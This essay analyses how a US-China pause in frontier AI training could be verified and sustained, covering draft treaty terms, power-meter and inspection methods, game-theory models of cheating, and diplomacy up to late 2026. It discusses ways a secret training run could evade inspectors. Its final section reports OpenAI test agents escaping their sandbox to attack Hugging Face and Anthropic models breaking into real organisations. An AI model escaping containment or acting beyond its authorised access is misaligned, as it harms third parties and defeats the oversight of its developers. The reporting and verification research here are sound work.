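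China's own production is the main challenge to the claim that copying the supply chain would take over a decade. Fithian says that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine, though it still needs other components from abroad. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, already sells the 910C AI chip. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia's H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than the 910C, and Huawei expects its future chips to improve more slowly than Nvidia's. Since an H200 calculates as fast as an H100, about 2,100 of Huawei's chips could train GPT-4 in a year. China can therefore already make chips good enough for models at GPT-4 level, though it may need a decade to match the whole supply chain.

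Some of Huawei's supply also came from TSMC, whose near-monopoly a pause would rely on. In 2024, processors that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, turned up in Huawei's AI chips. TSMC's near-monopoly did not prevent this because TSMC did not know where the processors would end up. A production ban would therefore need checks on buyers and deliveries as well as factories, and inspectors would need access to Chinese plants that do not depend on ASML's most advanced machines.

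## Checking that no one trains above the limit

Inspectors can know where chips are without knowing how they are being used, because the same H100s can run existing models for customers, which most pause proposals allow, or train a stronger model, which they forbid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors first exclude hardware that could not support a large training run, such as personal computers, and then check that nobody uses the rest for one.

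*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed design of this kind, a complete treaty text of 15 articles written by four researchers at MIRI. They believe the treaty would prevent superintelligence if states adopted it now, but they call its numbers guesses and concede that the political will is missing.

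### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. They would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and keep the rules up to date. Its director could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Taiwan could accept inspections without becoming a member, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

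| Training run | Rule | Share of GPT-4's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report | Up to 1/2,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 1/2,000 to 1/20 |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | Above 1/20 |
| Post-training of models older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | Above 1/200 |

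The ban starts at a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, and even DeepSeek-V3 used three times that much. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to allow for algorithmic progress. But people could keep using existing models, so the low limit on new training would in effect freeze AI at today's frontier.

New models could still surpass GPT-4, as Phi-4 did with compute just inside the monitored tier. The post-training cap is also close to what a reasoning model needs. If DeepSeek's chips worked as fast during post-training as during V3's pretraining, the 147,000 chip-hours used to train R1-Zero and R1 come to about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The true figure is probably lower because generating long answers uses chips less efficiently. A careful repeat of that training might therefore fit under the cap.

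For a run in the monitored tier, the developer would submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list. The Technical Body could examine the unfinished model and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of these clusters with their locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and network links. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to house them in a larger data centre and use them remotely.

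Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to match the training limits. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at half their maximum speed reach 10²² FLOP in a week but take two years to reach 10²⁴.

### A forbidden run, from purchase to detection

Suppose a company in a member state secretly tries to repeat GPT-4's training with 10,000 H100s. At the same speed per chip, the run would take 23 days.

The purchase would leave the earliest trace. The chips would cost more than $300 million, and Nvidia and the server makers would have records of who bought them. Authorities could compare these records with the register and ask where any unregistered chips were. New chips would be monitored from the factory onwards, so the company would have a better chance of avoiding detection with old or smuggled ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already been smuggled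 into China.

Next, the company needs a building for its chips, which would draw about as much power as 10,000 average American homes. Satellites can detect the cooling equipment, the substation and the waste heat. Electricity records can show that a site uses more power than its declared business explains. Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors to aluminium smelters to check that nobody has turned them into data centres. They think intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000 H100s, and are more hopeful about this than Koopmanschap and Barten.

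The company also needs many people. DeepSeek's paper on V3 lists 199 authors, and a data centre needs technicians, cooling engineers and suppliers. The agreement would cancel any confidentiality clause that stopped them from reporting a violation, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

If the company used a declared data centre instead, it would avoid the problems of buying and hiding chips. Inspectors would then have to detect the training run from the data centre's power use or the traffic between its chips. The table shows how little time they would have, and its last column lists the signals that Scher and colleagues rate as very useful for checks between states.

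| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to repeat GPT-4's training | Target for registering such clusters | Most useful signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, purchase records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 23 days | Day 1 | The same, plus black-market monitoring |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 8 months | Day 10 | Purchase records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
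| 100 | 4 months | 6 years | Day 100 | Purchase records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | 40 years | Year 2 | Purchase records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

A data centre with 100,000 chips could break the limit in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to monitor it continuously. Small clusters would take longer to break the limit, which gives inspectors more time, but they give off fewer signals to detect. The deadlines also conflict, because the treaty text gives states 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips, while the appendix allows two years to find the smallest clusters.

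Evidence of a hidden site could come from spies, intercepted messages or a whistleblower. Any member could then request a challenge inspection. The host state would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

The Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council vote against it. The veto is a serious weakness because these two states are the most able to run a large secret project. If one of them blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence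 agencies, which the agreement expects to work in parallel with the Technical Body.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests matching every publicly available model to a verified training run. A model with no match would be evidence of a violation, but this check would miss models that developers kept secret.

Once another state complained, the host state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order closer monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. If that failed, members could restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, but they would have to stop once the threat had ended. The deadlines for the host state's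 response would work for the 23-day run, but on 100,000 chips the same training would be over before the explanation was due.

### Telling training from inference

During training, thousands of chips work in sync. At each step, every chip processes its share of the data, then the chips exchange results and update the model's parameters. Their power use therefore rises and falls in a regular rhythm, often about once a second. During inference, users' requests arrive at irregular times, so power use fluctuates without a regular rhythm.

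Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect this rhythm. From five-minute recordings, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the recordings without a large training run. At that rate, a data centre with no large training run would set off about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would need to judge longer periods. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87 per cent of runs under the best disguise tested, and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1 per cent per run. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the computation needed for training by a factor of roughly two to four.

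The meter would be easy to trust because it sits outside the operator's control and needs only two readings a second. But all these results come from simulated data centres, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm.

Measurements from real hardware exist, but only from a single chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Parameter updates were especially easy to recognise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) also uses measurements from an H200, so this research has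 not yet extended to a full data centre.

The chip can report its own power use without a probe, but the operator's software passes on the readings and could falsify them. A probe needs physical access and probably inspectors on site. Gargiulo and Kulp also did not record any reinforcement learning, the method that produces reasoning models. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so a cap on post-training would need tests that specifically include it.

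Smaller training runs would remain legal, so detecting training with a meter would not be enough to establish a violation. Inspectors would also have to estimate how many operations the chips had performed and compare the total with the operator's declaration. To check the declaration, they could rerun a small random part of the work on computers they trust and see whether the results match.

Limits on the network between chips could prevent a forbidden training run, not just reveal it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) explains that inspectors could let chips communicate quickly within small groups, of 64 chips for example, but only slowly between groups. This would hardly affect inference, because an answer to a user is a few kilobytes of text. But training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 across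 several groups would require exchanging about 1.3 terabytes at each step, at two bytes per parameter. That would take about seven minutes over a link of 25 gigabits a second, while a training step normally takes seconds. Scher cautions that the right group size is unknown and that the limit would be less effective if developers learned to train with less communication.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, reviews these options, drawing on 18 expert interviews. It describes six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance alone.

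| Layer | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A detailed log of the chip's work | Some versions are common, but they are not secure against a state that owns the chips |
| Network taps | Whether data exchanged between chips fits the declared work | Devices and analysis still need development, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns | Whether declared work is real and adds up to the chips' total activity | Sensors exist, but inspectors need trusted computers and better tests |
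| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden sites or false declarations | Nearly ready, with unknown effectiveness |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Nearly ready, with unknown effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Any of these violations | Already in use, but hard for other states to confirm |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Baker co-wrote the power-meter study and Kulp co-wrote the current-probe study, so tests by independent teams would be valuable.

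Scher and colleagues accept an outside estimate that sufficiently secure chip features would take two to five years to develop. Until then, their plan would need inspectors permanently on site at data centres. Where inspectors could not give enough assurance, the chips would have to stay switched off. States could start the pause before the technology was ready, but some data centres might stand idle.

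A staged introduction could reduce that drawback. Scher and colleagues outline a sequence in which the United States and China begin with a joint declaration and research on verification. They then exchange yearly confidential reports on their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance. In the third stage, they negotiate the limits and test the inspection methods on each other. The agreement takes effect only after that. The stages have no dates. With each year of preparation, the sensors would improve, but there would also be more chips to trace, and forbidden runs would become cheaper.

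### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, think states don't need to wait for better sensors. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they propose "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question employees and examine data centres in person.

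Companies already keep most of these records, and some even log employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI systems to search the records for possible violations. Choussat and Khoja argue that it would then be extremely difficult to start an unapproved training run unnoticed.

Inspectors would also see what the computers were used for. They could check which abilities a post-training dataset targets, how long AI agents work unsupervised and how much computing power goes to automated AI research. These checks matter most for a freeze at today's frontier, where existing models may be able to improve algorithms through inference alone. A power meter cannot detect this, because a model designing a better training method draws power in much the same way as one answering customers.

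Whole-Lab Inspection covers only laboratories that inspectors know about. To find others, Choussat and Khoja would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power of declared projects, and use satellite images and electricity data as an extra check. They are confident that this would expose any large hidden project. Smuggled chips and incomplete records of old sales give reason to doubt this, because even a small gap in the count could hide an Astra-sized run.

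The designs also differ in what a rival would learn:

- Under Whole-Lab Inspection, it would see almost everything a company knows about building models, including failed experiments and future plans.
- Under the draft agreement, the Technical Body would pass everything it received to the United States and China unfiltered. That would include reports on code and data from monitored runs, though inspectors could not take data away from the training site. The register would also show each power where the other's chips are, which is useful to anyone planning to destroy them.
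- A meter on the building's power supply would reveal much less. A fast probe on a single chip is more sensitive, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals of this kind to recover a model's design and parameters.

Choussat and Khoja reply that companies cannot keep their secrets from a determined state, because employees change jobs and talk, spies can bribe them, and hackers can break in. This may be true of individual discoveries, but legal access to every code repository would provide far more complete and reliable information than theft. It would also give each side the other's best methods, so either could resume development from a stronger position if the agreement collapsed.

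Baker and colleagues favour devices that both sides have vetted and that report only whether a rule was followed. These would protect secrets better, but no one has yet built and tested a complete system.

### What stays hard to detect

Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether inspectors could find sites with 1,000 H100s, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could repeat GPT-4's training within a year, but with today's methods it would need about a century for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. If inspectors missed such sites, a return to GPT-4 level would therefore fail at once, while a freeze at today's frontier could hold until better algorithms had greatly shortened the larger run. In 2023, few organisations owned 1,000 H100s or knew how to train a model like GPT-4, so watching those few might have been enough.

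A developer could also spread a training run across many small sites. Under the draft agreement, chips that work on the same task count as one cluster even if they are far apart. But groups of up to 16 H100s could stay outside declared facilities, and inspectors cannot measure the power use or traffic of chips they do not know about. They would have to rely on sales records, informants and the technical difficulty of training across scattered chips. This kind of training is getting easier, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on it.

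States can hide a project more easily than companies can, because they can put it inside a military base, select loyal staff and keep their own police away. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive facilities replace some visits by foreign inspectors with automated checks, because armed forces and intelligence agencies would otherwise refuse to take part. But a secret project would also be easiest to protect in those facilities. Whistleblowers might still come forward, though Baker and colleagues note that this depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk that a rival is cheating against the risk of abandoning the agreement and resuming development themselves.

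## Why rival states would join a pause and keep to it

Inspection can reveal that a rival has cheated, but it does not give a government a reason to sign a pause or keep to it. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, treats that decision as a game between two countries. One leads in AI, the other follows, and each either pauses or advances. With Gan's example values, a country's payoffs are the same whether it leads or follows:

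| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 (mutual restraint) | 0.6 (left behind) |
| Country advances | 3.2 (unanswered breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

Each payoff is the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, multiplied by the value of what the country would then have, minus its costs. Survival is worth 1, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out and takes it all. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

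mutual restraint = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

unanswered breakout = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

race = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

left behind = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

If its rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer that they both pause and get 2.5 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

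The dilemma depends on how dangerous governments think a breakout is for the country that attempts it. If they put the risk of catastrophe from a single country's advance above 34 per cent, rather than at 20, the payoff from a breakout would fall below 2.5, and neither country would want to cheat on a rival that was pausing. Mutual racing would still be an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too. The two governments would then need reassurance about each other more than deterrence.

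### How long a leader can wait

In Gan's model the follower is six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's methods and models. If the leader halts, there is less and less to learn as the gap closes. With a constant speed of research, the follower draws level after

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan takes the catch-up time of 12 months from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and sets the other values to match. Diffusion then supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese laboratories would be about twice as far behind without an American leader to follow points in the same direction.

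The leader could therefore halt alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. Slowing down alone can still be worse than racing. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader slows whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. This reduces its own programme's risk of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, but the follower catches up just as AI becomes most dangerous, and the global risk rises from 80 to 97 per cent.

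If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the time the follower would need to close it shrinks. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months even during the pause, and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that breaks the pause at the start needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped, which gives the leader 12 months to respond. That time falls to 8.6 months if the follower waits a year and 5.7 months if it waits two.

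### The month when cooperation fails

An agreement in this model requires monitoring that can deter a breakout and that burdens each country less than mutual restraint benefits it.

If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back in a race worth 1.0. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of detection reaches

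(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 per cent

This chance has to be reached within the response window, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times per month that inspectors would detect an ongoing breakout:

monitoring needed = 0.383 / response window in months

Each country gains 1.5 more from mutual restraint than from a race, and loses 27 for each unit of monitoring. The most monitoring either will accept is therefore 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 a month. That rate is enough to deter a breakout only if the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on each country would lose more from the monitoring needed to deter a breakout than it gains from the agreement.

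| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

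Shared safety research makes the pause itself safer. In the example, it lowers the risk under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, each country will pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.44 months is enough to sustain cooperation. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts as long as the model applies, which is until month 31.8 of Gan's planned 36-month pause. After that, the pause would end before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.8 months, which is longer than they have even on the first day.

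Deterrence in this sense leaves a lot of risk. A 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheated anyway would escape detection 68 per cent of the time. Even at the highest level of monitoring both countries would pay for, a breakout on the first day would have about an even chance of going undetected until it was too late. And after both have signed and paid for inspections, each would still do best to race if it expected the other to race.

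The threat to restart must also be believable. Gan reruns the example with the much higher risks from his simulations, in which a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather fall behind than race, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation lasts only from then until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but governments gain so little from restraint that the agreement fails almost at once.

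### What carries over to GPT-4 level

Gan writes that the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence, and that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The model also begins with AI far more capable than GPT-4, which can automate machine-learning engineering, and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

The window would also shrink under a pause at GPT-4 level, because more chips or better algorithms help a secret project at any capability limit. But the dates don't apply to such a pause, because they depend on what a country gains by breaking out. Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position if it is overtaken even temporarily. In his simulation, the leader still reaches the final milestone first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months, so a breakout by the follower matters only if a temporary lead is useful in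 itself.

Under a 2023 freeze, a state that moved slightly ahead of GPT-4 would have gained a better chatbot. It would probably have needed years of cheating to reach anything decisive, so other governments would have had a long time to respond. But governments also saw less danger in AI then, so they would have gained less from restraint and tolerated less inspection. A freeze at today's frontier is closer to Gan's starting point, with less time to respond to cheating and more reason to accept inspections.

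A return to GPT-4 level would leave a short window, because open-weight models are already in circulation, and giving up existing products would make pausing costly. Under Gan's formulas, if the cost of pausing rose from 0.2 to 0.4, mutual restraint would have a payoff of 2.3, the countries would need a window of 10.9 months, and cooperation would fail around month 4. At a cost of 0.5, cooperation could not start.

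### Tax havens and the number of players

A pause is easier to keep between two countries than among many. Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett of MIRI) argued in 2023 that a pause lasting decades would probably need something like a world government. He compares AI with tax havens. Governments broadly want to keep taxes on capital from falling too low, but any country that undercuts the others attracts their capital, and repeated attempts to stop this have failed. Barnett thinks a country that broke an AI pause could gain far more, and might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. If some states refused to join, the others might have to go to war to make them. As training became cheaper, governments would also have to watch their own citizens more and more closely.

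Very few states could undercut a pause by training a frontier model, whereas almost any state can become a tax haven by changing its laws. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, all the companies that design AI chips and the factories that make them are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of them. If those two agreed to a pause, they could enforce it by controlling the chip supply chain, because a third country that wanted to break it would have nowhere to buy the hardware.

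This reply gets weaker with time. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, then after five years about 400 H100s could match GPT-6 Astra's training in a year, and a large number of governments and companies own that many. Barnett's comparison is therefore a weak objection to the early years of a freeze at today's frontier, but it becomes a strong one if the freeze lasts for decades without limits on research. It applies immediately to a return to GPT-4 level, because far smaller clusters are already enough to break that limit.

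### The price of being inspected

Gan counts the resources that monitoring requires. In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare for a different reason, which is that the openness that lets a state prove its compliance can also make it less secure. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness would reveal violations without endangering the inspected state, and for many weapons there may be no such level.

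In AI, the danger is revealing where a country's chips are and how its companies build models. Gan leaves this danger out, but his formulas can be used to estimate how much it could matter. If each country valued its loss of security at 0.3, a fifth of what it gains from restraint, cooperation would fail at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. At 0.65, cooperation could not start. Besides protecting trade secrets, devices that report only whether a country has followed the rules could therefore determine whether governments sign at all.

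Secrecy about capability also makes suspicion worse. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Muhammad Amir says he thinks Washington would not accept a freeze it could not confirm Beijing was honouring, and Beijing would not pause while American firms were ahead. His reason is that inspecting a model is much harder than inspecting a nuclear reactor. He prefers restraints that benefit a state whatever its rivals do, such as keeping a human in charge of lethal force or setting up a crisis line between governments.

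### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also restrain each other without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describes a stand-off called mutual assured AI malfunction, a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack. In this stand-off, a state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage it, starting with espionage and covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as strikes on data centres. Because each state expects this, none makes the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the major powers are already in roughly this position.

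In Gan's game, sabotage would increase the penalty for getting caught. If it cut a caught cheater's payoff from 1.0 to zero, a 22 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter a breakout, and cooperation could last until about month 30. A leader too afraid of a race to restart its own programme could also use sabotage to stop its rival without racing.

However, sabotage, like a treaty, works only if the project is found in time, and saboteurs don't have a treaty's inspectors to help them find it. Sabotage works best against a few large data centres. A government that expected attacks would spread its chips out, bury them or place them near civilians, and any copies of the model stored elsewhere would survive. A state might also strike on false intelligence, or mistake an ordinary commercial training run for a bid for dominance. Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, the launch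 of missiles. Nobody has defined how much progress in AI would justify bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, and a rival that doubts the threat has little reason to stop.

### The deal in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, gives the most detailed picture of an agreement that the United States and China might both accept. Its scenario runs from the present to 2040 and is offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, raise the permitted level of AI together, and pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts. Superintelligence does not arrive until 2040.

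*Introducing Plan A* describes a deal in which the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. All chips would go to licensed data centres that both sides audit. Existing companies could keep training and selling models there, under a capability ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries. Other states would follow the same rules in return for access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. According to Axios' *First look*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights".

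Plan A would address Coe and Vaynman's concern by making everyone's methods public, so that inspectors could not steal them. China would have reason to sign because it shares some of the fears about AI and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would suit it.

Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Gan's results show why an unequal deal would also be fragile. If the leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from restraint and has more reason to cheat, and cooperation ends at month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it ends at month 2.9.

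The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. As a rough check, if China had about 700,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026 and hid 1.5 per cent of them, it would keep 10,500 and need more than nine years for an Astra-sized run with today's methods. The United States had about 11 million, so hiding the same share would leave it about 170,000, enough for the same run in seven months. The same standard of inspection would therefore protect the United States much better than China. To limit both countries to 10,500 hidden chips, inspectors would have to find more than 99.9 per cent of the American ones.

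In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter wanted to restrict the spread of AI research and station American and Chinese experts permanently in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any highly efficient algorithm, and each could secretly use it on a few chips. The agreement would survive only if each government feared the technology enough to hold back even when nobody could check. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits if there was political will for them, but warned that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

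The United States doesn't have to wait for China before it starts limiting frontier development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that regulating at home first and seeking an international agreement afterwards may be better in practice. Domestic limits would also slow China by reducing the spread of US advances there.

Anthropic has set out a competing strategy, arguing that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped China from evading export controls and training on the output of American models. A longer lead would give Washington more time to respond to a breakout. In Gan's simulations, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. But China would also gain less from freezing the gap if it expected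 to stay two years behind. Anthropic has nevertheless backed having the option of a global pause. According to TRT World, the company says a pause would require companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

### What the two governments have agreed

Neither the US nor China has adopted anything like Plan A, but after a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both official texts. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments planned the next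 exchange for November.

The American aims are modest. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

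Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not explain what they are.

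Amir recommends these kinds of restraint because each country benefits from them even if the other cheats. A limit on training does not have this advantage, and Trump rejected the idea on the same day. He told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

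Xi is more supportive of international rules, but his policy also conflicts with a pause. In July he urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. He has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Most plans for a halt would restrict the release of strong open-weight models, which are a large part of what China offers those countries.

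The two governments disagree more openly about chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump also suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's current Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the best. Under a pause, the two governments would have to run the chip supply together, but for now the United States uses it as leverage against China, and China is trying to stop depending on it.

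Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Before the leaders' September meeting, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. The Institute for Progress, also a Washington think tank, wants them to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have already held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, according to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Joint work on verification would not commit either side to a pause, but it could lower the cost of monitoring, one of the inputs that most affect how long cooperation lasts in Gan's model.

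## What companies and national laws have done so far

The United States and China have not agreed on a pause, but companies can stop their own training, and governments can regulate the companies in their territory. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work in 2026, providing the first direct evidence of how voluntary pauses work among competitors.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed an attack by its own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. They took more than 17,000 separate actions over one weekend, according to *sept 2026 update* (2026) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign for non-profit control of OpenAI. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause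 in the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

Anthropic's models had also broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations. For several weeks, it had also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

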